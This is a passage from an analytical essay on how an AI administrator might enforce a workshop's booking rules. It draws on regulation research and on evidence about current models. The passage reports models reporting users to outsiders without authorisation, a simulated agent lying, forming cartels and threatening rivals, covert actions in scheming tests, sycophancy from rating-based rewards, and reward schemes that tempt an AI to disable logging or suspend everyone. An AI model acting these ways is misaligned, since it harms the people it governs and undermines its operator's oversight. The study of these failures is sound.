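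This weakens the case for treating graduated sanctions as essential, but written records can't show how often neighbours warned offenders informally first. The study also covered only commons that had lasted a long time, so it can't show whether those with graduated sanctions were less likely to collapse.

### Does gradual escalation work?

Van der Heijden looked for evidence on responsive regulation, the wider theory that includes the pyramid. From 1,012 articles, he selected 65 that assessed how well it worked. Thirty of these were based on direct observation and covered 24 separate cases, 19 of which involved some form of tit for tat.

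| Result compared with other approaches | Cases |
|---|---|
| Better | 8 |
| Worse | 6 |
| Depended on how people carried it out, or no clear difference | 10 |

The count of eight against six is no reason to prefer the pyramid, because half of the favourable results came without figures and counting cases gives a weak study as much weight as a strong one. Van der Heijden summarises the evidence as "it depends" and considers it strong only for taxation, where even modest government efforts tend to have large results.

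According to the review, escalation works better when the regulator deals with the same people repeatedly, explains the steps at the start and is known to follow through. A workshop with weekly sessions meets the first condition, and the AI can meet the second with one message. Following through depends on the owner's review time. Escalation works less well when officials apply it inconsistently. In one study that van der Heijden cites, inspectors' responses depended partly on how willing they thought a firm was to improve and on how often they dealt with it. An AI could apply the same written steps to everyone, though its operator would still have to check that it did.

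Some regulators have done well by starting with strict enforcement. In the Chinese province of Jiangsu, this made it clear that new energy rules were real. Officials became more flexible once they knew which firms were willing to comply, and energy savings increased. An early fine may be useful where people have learned to ignore a rule. In the workshop, though, each fine uses some of the owner's time, while the AI can send 120 warnings without using any.

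### Objections to the pyramid

Baldwin and Black, who studied British regulators, including those for fishing and waste, think the pyramid suits some violators much better than others. Firms may respond to competition or to the habits of their industry more than to the regulator. If a regulator already knows that a group ignores advice, starting with advice wastes time. Returning to milder responses can also be difficult, because a firm that has just paid a penalty may no longer trust the official who imposed it. And the regulator may have no credible threat at the top of the pyramid, because courts impose trivial fines or because the only serious penalty is too drastic to use.

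Mascini (2013), in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, adds that gradual escalation has proved hard to carry out, and thinks practitioners liked the pyramid partly because it justified the professional autonomy they wanted. An AI may likewise find flexible rules easier to work with, but an operator should be wary of giving it broad discretion because members need to know what will happen if they overrun again.

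Escalation can also create the resistance it is meant to overcome. Van der Heijden describes a "vicious circle of antagonism", in which harsh enforcement makes people who already distrust a regulator distrust it more. Firms tend to see inspectors as harsher than they mean to be, and those who know little about the rules may experience escalation as bullying. Gezelius argues that tit for tat is most likely to work when the law agrees with local morality, including people's views about who is to blame. If most members think it's considerate to stay and clean a machine, rising fines for doing so will probably turn them against the AI.

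The most important objection about proportionality comes from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, as summarised by Baldwin and Black. She argues that the pyramid bases the response much more on whether someone cooperates than on how serious the violation was. A firm that did widespread harm may get only advice because it was helpful afterwards, while a firm that made a minor mistake may be punished heavily for being difficult. In the workshop, a charming member who delayed someone by an hour could get a warning, and a rude one who was five minutes late could get a fine.

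### Braithwaite's replies

Braithwaite has changed the theory in response to some of these problems. According to Baldwin and Black, he now recommends negotiating with well-meaning firms, deterring calculating ones and removing the licences of those that are irrational or incompetent, though he still wants regulators to begin by talking to everyone. The revised theory answers the complaint about wasted advice, but it requires the regulator to judge people's motives correctly. An AI that wrongly labelled a member as calculating would punish that member for its own mistake.

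On his website, John Braithwaite describes listening as more fundamental than the pyramid. He has also added a second pyramid of supports, which helps people who already do well to do even better, raising the standard for others. A workshop might give members who reliably finish on time first choice of Saturday slots.

Weak regulators are a harder case. In *Responsive regulation and developing economies*, Braithwaite (2005) concedes that a pyramid needs "a big stick" at its peak and that big sticks are expensive. But he argues that persuasion and social pressure are cheap, so a regulator with few resources can benefit from using them first. It can also recruit others, such as businesses and charities, to add pressure. The workshop owner, with 30 reviews a week, is similarly limited, so a waiting member who politely asks for the machine may achieve more than a fine the owner has no time to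 approve.

In *Minimally Sufficient Deterrence*, Braithwaite (2018) argues against maximum deterrence because it can crowd out people's pride in obeying the law, though he also considers too little dangerous. This supports modest penalties, but it doesn't answer Yeung, because two people could still get different penalties for the same violation. The AI can partly answer her by letting cooperation reduce a penalty, but never letting rudeness or a lack of remorse raise it above what the violation deserves. It should judge cooperation by later finishing times, not apologies.

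### Does fair treatment improve compliance?

How fairly an authority treats people may matter as much as the penalties it imposes. Tom Tyler, the psychologist who thinks policymakers overrate deterrence, argues that people comply more willingly when they see an authority as legitimate, and that fair procedures lead them to see it that way. Researchers usually divide a fair procedure into four parts: letting people give their side, deciding neutrally, treating people with respect, and showing trustworthy motives.

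Tyler and others tested this at drink-driving checkpoints in Queensland, Australia. *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, by Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, reports that the usual encounter lasted about 20 seconds and consisted mostly of instructions for the breath test. At randomly chosen checkpoints, officers also told drivers how many people died on the roads, thanked them and invited questions. Drivers there were more satisfied and more likely to say that their views on drink-driving had changed. But the researchers relied on surveys, so they couldn't show that anyone drove drunk less often.

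In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (2022), Weisburd, Telep and colleagues measured crime as well as opinions. They chose 120 high-crime streets in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston, and randomly assigned half to officers with five days of training in fair procedure and half to officers with only basic training in patrolling such streets. The trial involved 28 officers in all and lasted nine months in each city.

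Observers who didn't know which officers had the training rode along on 129 shifts and found that trained officers listened more and were disrespectful less often. The trained officers also made over 60% fewer arrests. Recorded crime on their streets was 14% lower than if it had followed the trend on the other streets. Residents there were less likely to think the police harassed people or used too much force.

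The trial supports fair treatment better than it supports Tyler's explanation for why it works. Residents of the two sets of streets didn't differ significantly in how fair or legitimate they thought the police were. The training may have reduced crime in some other way, or opinions may not have changed because untrained officers still did about half of the policing on those streets. The crime result is also modest. Emergency calls fell by less, and that fall could have been chance, as could the smaller difference in recorded crime after the trial ended. Fewer arrests can also lead to fewer recorded crimes, but Weisburd and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the fall was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests.

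An AI administrator will mostly deal with people in writing, so another experiment in Queensland is closer to its situation. In 2017, about half of 16,155 drivers caught by speed cameras received a letter with their fine. The letter explained how many people speeding had killed, how officials set speed limits and what the money from fines paid for. Over the next year, drivers aged 25 and over who got the letter had 11% fewer speeding fines than those who got only the fine. The letter made no clear difference to younger drivers or to other traffic offences. Nobody asked the drivers whether they felt fairly treated, so the information about deaths, rather than a sense of fairness, may have caused the drop. Still, adding a page of explanation takes an AI almost no effort, and the drivers who got the letter were fined just as much as the others.

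The workshop AI can put this into its warnings. A good warning would state when the session ended, how long the next member had to wait and the penalty for another overrun. It would also tell the member how to report a jam or a late start, and that the owner decides disputes. If the AI asks for the member's side, it has to be willing to cancel the warning based on the answer.

### A ladder for the workshop

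The workshop's ladder counts only overruns that delay somebody, and the step a member faces depends on how many of these they have had in the past 12 weeks. Members hear about all five steps before the first fine.

| Step | Trigger | Evidence needed | Can the AI or owner undo it? | Way back down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General notice | Harmful overruns are rising | Weekly totals, after checking that recording hasn't changed | Yes, with a correction | The AI stops the notices when overruns return to normal |
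| Personal warning | First harmful overrun | The log, and no sign of a fault or late start | Yes, by deleting it | It expires after 12 weeks |
| $20 fine | Second in 12 weeks | A separate record that agrees, the member's reply and the owner's approval | Mostly, with a refund | Each overrun stops counting after 12 weeks |
| $40 fine | Third in 12 weeks | The same, plus a fresh check of the earlier overruns | Mostly, with a refund | The member gets $20 back after eight sessions in a row that end on time |
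| Two-week suspension | Fourth in 12 weeks | The owner reads the full record, hears the member and approves it | No, because the member has lost the time | It ends automatically, and the next overrun brings a $20 fine |

The AI needs stronger evidence for steps that are harder to undo. A mistaken warning does little damage, but it would turn the member's next overrun into a fine, so the AI has to recheck earlier overruns before it escalates. The larger fine stays at $40 even if the owner decides against a suspension, like the 12-gulden cap on manure.

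A member who overruns a third time, after a warning and a fine, can no longer claim not to know the rule and is therefore more to blame. This justifies a moderately larger fine without punishing the first two overruns again, even though the person waiting loses no more time than before. It wouldn't justify doubling the fine indefinitely.

A member may also overrun repeatedly through bad luck. About 20 overruns a week, or 5% of sessions, are accidents. If every accident delayed somebody and accidents were spread randomly among the 400 members, about 47 members would have at least two in any 12 weeks. About eight would have three or more, and one might reach the threshold for suspension without ever staying late on purpose. The AI therefore has to ask for a reason before each fine and excuse accidents that it can verify. A member who stays late on purpose every week looks different, because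 they reach their fourth overrun in four weeks.

If overruns counted for only six weeks, about 13 members would have two accidents within that time. But a shorter period would also let members deliberately stay late more often. Since the first overrun brings only a warning, a member could stay late once every 12 weeks and never pay. If all 100 members who are willing to stay late did this, they would cause about eight overruns a week, compared with about 17 under a six-week period. Twelve weeks seems a reasonable compromise, and the owner can adjust it once it is clear from the log which problem is more common.

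Even with the ladder, the owner's time limits how many fines the AI can issue. At 120 overruns a week, the AI could warn all 100 willing members in the first week. If they all stayed late again in the second, the owner could approve only 30 fines, so the AI would still have to introduce fines for one group at a time. At 40 overruns a week, many would be first overruns that need only a warning, so the owner should have time to review every repeat.

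### When to skip steps

Baldwin and Black think a regulator may have to go straight to the higher levels when it is controlling a potentially catastrophic risk. Braithwaite's theory allows this too, since he treats talking first as a presumption that compelling reasons can override. If a member removes the guard from a saw, the administrator shouldn't just send a reminder and allow three more chances.

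Even then, the AI should separate stopping the danger from punishing the member. It can refuse that member's saw bookings as soon as it receives one credible report, and ask the owner to inspect the machine that day. The member loses little if the report is wrong. A suspension still needs the owner's approval and the stronger evidence in the last row of the table, because the danger has already stopped and there is time to find out what happened.

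The AI could also skip the warning when a member stays two hours into someone else's slot. Warnings help people who misunderstood the rule, and nobody could think that cleaning up takes two hours. A $20 fine is well within what a first overrun of that length deserves. If a member keeps overrunning because of a disability or a faulty machine, the AI should change the booking or get the machine repaired instead of warning or punishing them.

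The AI should not respond more severely to a person because overruns have risen across the workshop or because that person has appealed. An AI that escalates when people refuse to cooperate could easily mistake an appeal against a fine for a refusal.

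## How do current AI models use this kind of authority?

The workshop's ladder works only if the AI remembers past overruns, notices when a member reaches the next step, and acts on it. Luna, the AI manager of the San Francisco shop Andon Market, wrote itself a similar ladder and then lost track of it. Luna is the best-documented case of a current model with power over people's jobs, but the case covers only one shop and one dismissal. Most of the other evidence comes from experiments in which older models judged short written cases.

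### Luna and the late employee

Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) describes the attendance policy in the staff handbook Luna wrote. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. One employee was then late for 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, the third late arrival would have come around the fourth shift.

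TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass without comment. Once, when nobody else was working, the employee opened the shop 68 minutes late. The employee had also bought snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

Luna considered dismissal only after people at Andon Labs asked it to do "a deep memory search" for its guidelines and to think about whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found the policy but recommended only a warning. A staff member then pointed out that the employee had already had several formal talks and a written warning. Luna went through the whole record and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as the alternative. Humans reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Perrigo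 (2026) reported the dismissal in *Time* on 14 August, in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*.

Reports differ on who gave the earlier warnings. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* both credit Luna with months of escalating warnings and extra training. But TechFeed reports that Luna and Mona, the AI manager of Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, Andon Labs' staff had to tell the AI that the employee had been warned before. Both versions could be true if the warnings came after the 27 late arrivals, or from humans at Andon Labs. (The reports also differ on whether Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.) Either way, Luna wasn't applying escalating penalties in order, because it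 lacked the employee's warning history.

Whether the warnings were clear matters to the employee, because someone whose manager keeps excusing their lateness can reasonably conclude that the rule has lapsed. The dismissal followed the policy if the warnings were clear, but otherwise the employee had little reason to expect it after months of lax enforcement.

### Was Luna lenient or forgetful?

Luna might have known about the rule and the lateness and decided to be kind. It might have forgotten the rule. Or it might have had all the information it needed and never considered whether to enforce the rule. An operator would have to fix each of these differently.

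Forgetting clearly played a part, since Andon Labs said the handbook had "disappeared" from Luna's memory. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at a time, so a policy it wrote months ago has no effect unless something prompts the model to look it up.

But forgetting can't be the whole explanation. Luna had recorded six late arrivals, twice as many as its policy allowed before a warning, and a manager could see that this was a problem without checking the handbook. The Next Web observes that all of Luna's important decisions so far have followed a human prompt. Luna also sounds more absent than kind in the account of an employee who told Pirate Wires (2026) that it was "a damn near non-entity" and that working under it was "the easiest job I've ever had".

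It is harder to tell how lenient Luna was. It recommended only a warning after 17 late arrivals, but that was the first step in the policy, and Luna didn't yet know about the earlier warnings. The leave requests are better evidence. Luna and Mona approved all 26 that TechFeed mentions, and Luna also approved a seven-day working week that may have broken Californian labour law. But Gulf News' *An AI manager hires staff, handles orders, and runs daily operations* reports a Stockholm café worker's complaint that Mona overlooked requests for time off and often contacted him outside working hours, so Mona's approvals don't necessarily mean it was generous.

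Andon Labs also gave the dismissal decision to seven models, three times each. This largely removed the effects of memory and initiative, because the models only had to decide. Four recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. GPT-4o, an older model that Andon Labs tested afterwards, recommended it in 20% of runs. Models seem to differ in how lenient they are, but three runs each is very few. A model that recommends dismissal half the time has a one-in-eight chance of recommending it in all three runs.

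Poor memory and lack of initiative are the easier faults to fix. Ordinary software could count late arrivals, show the AI its own policy after the third, and require a decision. The workshop's booking system could do the same with overruns. An AI could still excuse every member it was asked about, but the owner would have a record of each time it did.

### Punishing unfair splits

Experiments with single decisions mostly suggest the opposite. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,159 people with 4,068 simulated participants, created by giving different personas to four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1).

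Each participant watched one player divide 30 points between themselves and someone else. Some splits were equal, and the unfair ones ranged from 16–14 to 20–10. The participant had 10 points of their own and could reduce the divider's earnings to zero by giving up between zero and nine of them, depending on the round. Since the participant had no stake in the split, punishing was purely a way to enforce fairness.

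All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished 30% of the time, for example, o3-mini would punish about 83% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 95%.

People punished more as the split became more unfair, while the models' punishment rate jumped as soon as the split went from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed about the same. The cost of punishing also influenced the models less. Liu and colleagues estimated that it contributed about 31% to people's decisions and between 11% and 28% to the models' decisions. GPT-3.5 even punished more when punishing cost more.

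An administrator that behaved like this would be a poor choice for the workshop because it would treat a two-minute overrun much like a two-hour one and use up the owner's 30 reviews without considering whether each was worthwhile.

The experiment may exaggerate the problem, though. The only punishment available was to take everything the divider had, so a model that objected to a 16–14 split couldn't take just one point. Models also can't spend points, so it isn't surprising that they gave them up easily. And o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, were more sensitive than the other two to how many points they had to give up to punish. Most leading models now reason before answering, so they may be less strict than these four, which all date from early 2025 or before.

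In the main experiment, participants rated their emotions after seeing the split. Both people and models punished less without this step, and it had a larger effect on three of the four models than on people. An operator who asks an AI how it feels about a member's behaviour before it chooses a penalty may therefore get a harsher one.

### When the law and sympathy conflict

A strict administrator might still be fair if it ignores things that should make no difference. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested this by repeating an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 American federal judges and later with 91 students.

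The participants heard an appeal in a war crimes case. A general had supplied an army that murdered civilians, and they had to decide whether he was guilty of aiding the crimes if he hadn't specifically directed his help towards them. Half the participants read an earlier ruling that supported upholding his conviction, and half read one that supported overturning it. The researchers also varied the general's character, which had no bearing on the legal question. In one version he deeply regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, and in the other he showed no remorse and mocked the court.

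Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four combinations. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction. Its figures were calculated from the rates and differences in their paper.

| Earlier ruling | General | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Supports upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
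| Supports overturning | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Supports overturning | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Unlike GPT-4o and the students, the judges went easier on the sympathetic general, although no judge mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. GPT-4o and the judges differed most in the first row, where GPT-4o always upheld the conviction and most judges overturned it. The judges' figures are imprecise because each is based on only six to ten people. The small samples may explain why the judges upheld the sympathetic general's conviction more often when the earlier ruling was in his favour.

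Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. The model often acknowledged the general's good qualities but dismissed them as outweighed or irrelevant, and its decisions still didn't depend significantly on which general it was judging. They also tried many other models and got largely the same results.

Whether this makes GPT-4o a better judge depends on what judges are for, which Posner and Saran leave open. For an AI administrator, ignoring charm is mostly an advantage, because a polite member wouldn't be punished less than a rude one. But administrators also have to recognise personal circumstances that matter, such as a disability or a jammed machine, and this experiment didn't include any.

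GPT-4o upheld 38 of 50 convictions even when the earlier ruling supported overturning them. Posner and Saran suspect it is biased towards confirming the lower court's decision. It may also have missed details, because it worked from summaries of the trial judgment and the earlier ruling, which were too long for it to use in full. An operator considering letting an AI hear appeals against another AI's fines should check for this bias first.

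### The letter of a rule and its purpose

The general's case depended on what the law was. Other experiments test whether a model will apply a clear rule even when that defeats the rule's purpose. In one by DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, a model had $10 to buy flour that cost $10.01, and it almost always refused to buy it. *From Literal to Liberal* (Khan, 2025) describes this result and tests GPT-4o on 20 similar conflicts.

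Without any special instructions, GPT-4o gave the answer that Khan considered sensible in 16 of the 20 cases. In one of the other four, it refused to buy a new employee a $1,501.50 laptop because the budget was $1,500. When it was asked to think step by step, its score fell to 15. In one case, it had sensibly accepted a return without a receipt, but when told to reason first, its reasoning led it to apply the policy. A prompt that made it identify the purpose of each rule, and decide whether the rule was a hard limit or a guideline, raised the score to 19.

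That prompt produced the "wrong" answer in one case, which shows how much the score depends on the grader's judgment. Someone asked a home assistant to switch off a smoke detector for 15 minutes of maintenance. Khan had decided in advance that the sensible answer was yes, but GPT-4o refused on safety grounds, and Khan came to prefer its answer. With only 20 cases, one disputed answer changes the score by five percentage points.

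Most of these examples also involve a limit on what the AI itself may do, and strictness there is often good. An assistant that won't overspend by a cent without asking is annoying, but the strictness matters because an administrator that decides for itself which of its operator's limits are serious is dangerous. The return without a receipt is closer to an administrator's work, because the model is applying a rule to somebody else. The workshop AI should be flexible about a member who finishes two minutes late, but strict about its own duty to get the owner's approval for a fine.

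### Reporting people to outsiders

Some models have exceeded their authority by contacting outside bodies without being asked. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it disclosed that the model sometimes emailed the police or the media in tests where its users appeared to be committing serious crimes. This happened when the model had suitable tools and its instructions encouraged it to take initiative. The crimes were fictional, so the tests don't measure how often such reports would be wrong about real people.

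An administrator has more opportunities than most AI systems to make such reports, because it holds records of what people did wrong. A false report to the police can harm a member far more than a $20 fine, and the AI can't withdraw it as easily. In some cases an AI should still be able to contact someone outside, such as an ombudsman when its operator orders it to issue unlawful debts. The operator or the law should name that person in advance and limit what the AI may send. If the workshop AI suspects a member of stealing a drill, it should tell the owner and let the owner decide whether to call the police.

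### Strict in one decision, lax over months?

These results could mean that models are too strict when they judge a single case and too lax when they hold a role for months. A plausible reason is that an experiment presents the rule and the violation side by side with little else to consider, while in a long-running role hundreds of messages separate the two, many from people who want a favour.

Several results don't fit, however. In single decisions, GPT-4o upheld every conviction of the sympathetic general when the earlier ruling supported it, but recommended dismissing Luna's late employee in only 20% of runs. Andon Labs also replayed Luna's search for a replacement 21 times with different models. These were single decisions too, and the models were lenient in all of them, recommending hiring an applicant who had several warning signs.

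A long-running role doesn't seem to make every model as mild as Luna, either. In a simulated vending business, Claude Opus 5 made more money than any other AI Andon Labs had tested. But according to the company's summary, which Gizmodo quotes, "it also lies, forms illegal cartels, threatens rivals, and refuses to pay refunds". Opus 5 did this to competitors and customers, so we can't conclude that it would be a harsh boss.

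Another possibility is that models tend to give way to whoever is asking. Staff asked for time off and got it. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which the company's employees goaded an AI shopkeeper into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. When Andon Labs asked whether the late employee was really the right fit, Luna eventually recommended dismissal. In 18 of the 21 hiring replays, the model favored checking references once Andon Labs reminded it of the dismissed employee. Luna then couldn't reach any of the referees, and in 17 of the 21 replays the model recommended hiring the applicant anyway.

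If this explanation is right, it is more worrying than simple softness, since an AI that is lenient with employees because they ask nicely would also offer them little protection against an operator who wanted to get rid of them. But the explanation doesn't fit every result, because GPT-4o didn't give way when Posner and Saran told it to consider sympathy.

The answer may also depend on the model. LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026) gives figures from Andon Labs' tests of conflicts between staff and the business. GLM 5.2 sided with the employee 63% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74% of the time. LobsterBlog, a newsletter that an AI agent appears to write, is a weak source, but differences of that size would fit the dismissal replays.

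There is too little evidence to choose between these explanations. Everything here about long-running roles comes from projects that Andon Labs ran or helped to run, which had a handful of employees in total. The main experiments on single judgements used models from early 2025 or before. None of this work tested one model on the same violation both as a fresh case and after three months in charge. So an owner who tests an AI on twenty sample overruns and finds it a little too strict can't assume that it will still be issuing fines months later.

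## How could a model be trained to judge these cases well?

AI companies already train their models to follow written descriptions of good behaviour. These descriptions cover some of what an AI administrator needs, such as accepting human oversight, but include very little about how to treat people who break rules. An operator would have to write that guidance and then find a way to train the model to follow it.

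### What developers already ask of their models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its GPT models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which announces a new version, explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the new version's five core values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A workshop member facing a fine is affected by it, and a decent manager would normally hear the member's side before imposing it.

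The new version is clearer about the operator's authority. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) that models should support correction and shutdown, say when they disagree, and not get around a restriction by delegating. The workshop AI therefore couldn't avoid the owner's review by having another program issue the fines. If it thought the owner's policy was bad, it should say so but not substitute its own. OpenAI also wants models to be cautious when something looks unusual. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes an agent that pays bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed.

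The status of the governed is less clear. The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions from OpenAI above those from developers, and developers' instructions above users'. The workshop owner would probably count as the developer. A member who messages the AI through an app would count as a user, whose requests the model should honour unless they conflict with higher-ranked instructions. If the AI read the same message in an email inbox, the message would be only information, with no authority. Treating it as information suits an administrator better, because the AI should weigh a member's request to cancel a fine as evidence, not follow it as an instruction.

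OpenAI also gave developers "broad latitude" in 2025, reasoning that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will lose out to competitors. Competition does little to protect an employee or a benefit claimant who can't easily leave. OpenAI does set some firm limits that protect third parties, such as bans on using its models for mass surveillance or "targeted or scaled exclusion", and Mowshowitz reports that these are unchanged. However, the October version newly lets users override the instruction to control side effects. When an AI enforces rules, the people who suffer the side effects often can't override its instructions.

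Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement. Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, to prefer cautious actions to drastic ones, and to consider the interests of people it isn't working for. If Claude objects to an order, it should raise concerns or decline. For now, Anthropic wants it to more or less rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models, but Anthropic says some specialised models don't fully fit it, so an operator using one of those as an administrator would have to check which principles still applied.

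Neither document seems to give detailed guidance on enforcement, such as how much evidence a fine requires or what to do when 120 people break the same rule. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) says that little independent guidance exists for writing such documents, and offers some. Both companies let anyone copy their texts freely, so an operator could take one and add a chapter on enforcement.

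### Teaching principles and their reasons

Suppose the workshop owner's chapter includes this principle: "Ask for the member's account before proposing a fine, because the log can't record everything that went wrong." Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for training a model on principles like this. The model answers an invented case, criticises its answer in light of a principle, and rewrites it. The developer then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that follows the principles better. The developer uses these choices for reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat what scores well.

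Teaching a model the reasons for its principles may matter as much as teaching the principles themselves. Anthropic expects that explaining its intentions makes training more likely to produce good values. Its post *Teaching Claude why* (2026) supports this with tests in which a model could do something harmful, such as blackmail, to protect itself or its goals. Training on examples of good behaviour reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included reasoning about the model's values, the rate fell to 3%. This is encouraging for training an administrator, which will face many situations that its owner didn't foresee. But the tests didn't measure whether a model treats rule-breakers fairly.

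### Training a model to reason from a specification

OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct method. The developer shows a model a case along with the relevant part of the specification, and the model reasons through the case step by step. Another model, which can also see the specification, grades the results. The developer keeps the good ones, deletes the specification from their prompts, and trains the model on them. This teaches the model to recall the relevant rules and reason from them without seeing them in the prompt. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that follow the specification.

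In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach models not to act covertly against their instructions. They report that OpenAI's o3 took covert actions in 13% of tests before training and 0.4% afterwards. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which explains part of the improvement. Honesty towards an operator is important for an administrator, but the tests didn't involve governing anyone.

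In the workshop, the method would work best for stable principles, such as never penalising a member for appealing. The owner should still give the AI the current fines for every decision. A model that had memorised the $20 fine might keep proposing it after the owner reduced it to $10.

### Training on documents about the specification

A model can learn the wrong lesson from a good example. If the workshop AI learns from cases in which it forgave members whose machines had jammed, it might conclude that people shouldn't be penalized for what they couldn't control. It might also conclude that anyone who complains should be forgiven, because the examples fit that rule too.

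*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026) describes a way to influence which lesson a model learns from examples, by first training it on many synthetic documents that discuss its specification and the reasons behind it. In one experiment, models learned the same preferences about cheese, but their documents gave different reasons for them. When the documents explained the preferences as support for America, the model also expressed other pro-American views. When the reason was affordability, the model came to favour affordability more generally. In another test, the method reduced harmful behaviour by an AI agent in simulated workplace dilemmas from 54% to 7%. This agent also had nobody to govern, so the experiment can't show whether documents about fair enforcement would make an AI enforce rules fairly.

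### Practising on simulated populations

The remaining method most closely resembles the job itself. The developer builds a simulated workshop and fills it with AI agents that try to finish their jobs but make mistakes and sometimes lie. The AI administrator runs the workshop for several simulated months and receives a score. Training makes the decisions that led to high scores more likely, and the process repeats with different members and different causes of overruns.

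*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) trained an AI planner to set tax rates for simple AI agents that gathered materials, traded and built houses. The planner's rates improved a combined measure of equality and productivity by 16% compared with a leading formula from economics. The agents also learned, and they avoided tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Setting policy for agents that adapt is useful practice for an AI administrator, because real people also adapt to its policies.

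In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an AI on simulated players and then tested it on people. Players could keep their money or put some into a common fund, and the AI learned how to share out the proceeds. The simulated players imitated people from earlier games. New human players then tried the AI's method and methods designed by humans, and a majority voted for the AI's. It penalised free-riders and partly made up for unequal starting wealth. This is the best evidence here that training on simulated people can carry over to real ones. However, the AI only divided money by a formula and never had to decide whether somebody's excuse was true.

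The simulated members have to resemble the real ones. An AI trained on agents like Anchor, which wanted conflict and treated being reported as more of it, would learn that fines are useless, while one trained on agents that always obeyed after a warning would learn that fines are unnecessary. Varying the members between runs would help because the AI would have to find out what kind of people it was governing.

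### What should the reward be?

Practice also requires a score, and most obvious scores would teach the workshop AI to do its job badly. Suppose the simulated workshop has 120 overruns a week, of which 70 delay another member by 15 minutes each. The AI is considering five policies:

| Policy | Recorded overruns | Sanctions | Approvals minus disapprovals | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop logging overruns | 0 | 0 | +50 | 1,050 |
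| Suspend all 400 members | 0 | 400 | −400 | 24,000 |
| Fine 30 members a week | 120 | 30 | −10 | 1,550 |
| Excuse every overrun | 120 | 0 | +50 | 1,050 |
| Lengthen the slots | 40 | 0 | +20 | 660 |

If the owner rewards the AI for reducing recorded overruns, the AI earns the most reward by switching off the log or suspending everyone. Either action brings the count to zero, while lengthening the slots still leaves 40 overruns.

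Rewarding the AI for imposing sanctions would also encourage it to suspend everyone. If suspensions needed the owner's approval, the AI would have to settle for fines, which would give it a reason to keep overruns common. With 120 overruns a week, it could use all 30 of the owner's reviews, but with 20 overruns it could fine only 20 people. It could also start pursuing overruns of ten seconds.

The approval figures assume that members approve if they overrun without a penalty, disapprove if somebody delays or punishes them, and otherwise don't answer. On that assumption, 120 members approve and 70 disapprove when the AI excuses everyone. Koster and colleagues' players could outvote the free-riders, but here more people benefit from laxity than are harmed by it. The result would be worse if the AI asked only the members it had dealt with, since people waiting for a machine may never contact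 the AI. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's reward.

The last column combines several kinds of harm:

cost = minutes members wait + 60 × sessions lost + 100 × wrongful fines + minutes of the owner's time

For example, fining 30 members a week leaves the 1,050 minutes of waiting unchanged, because the expected fine is too low to deter anyone. It also takes 300 minutes of review and adds 200 points if two of the fines are wrongful. Lengthening the slots reduces waiting to 300 minutes if 20 of the remaining 40 overruns delay somebody. The owner also spends 360 minutes opening for an extra slot on five evenings so that nobody loses a session. Lengthening the slots is now the best of the five policies, and suspending everyone is by far the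 worst.

Scores for a single week would still be misleading. Fining one group of members at a time takes about a month to reduce overruns, so the AI would learn to avoid this method unless each practice run lasted much longer than a month.

### Gaming the combined measure

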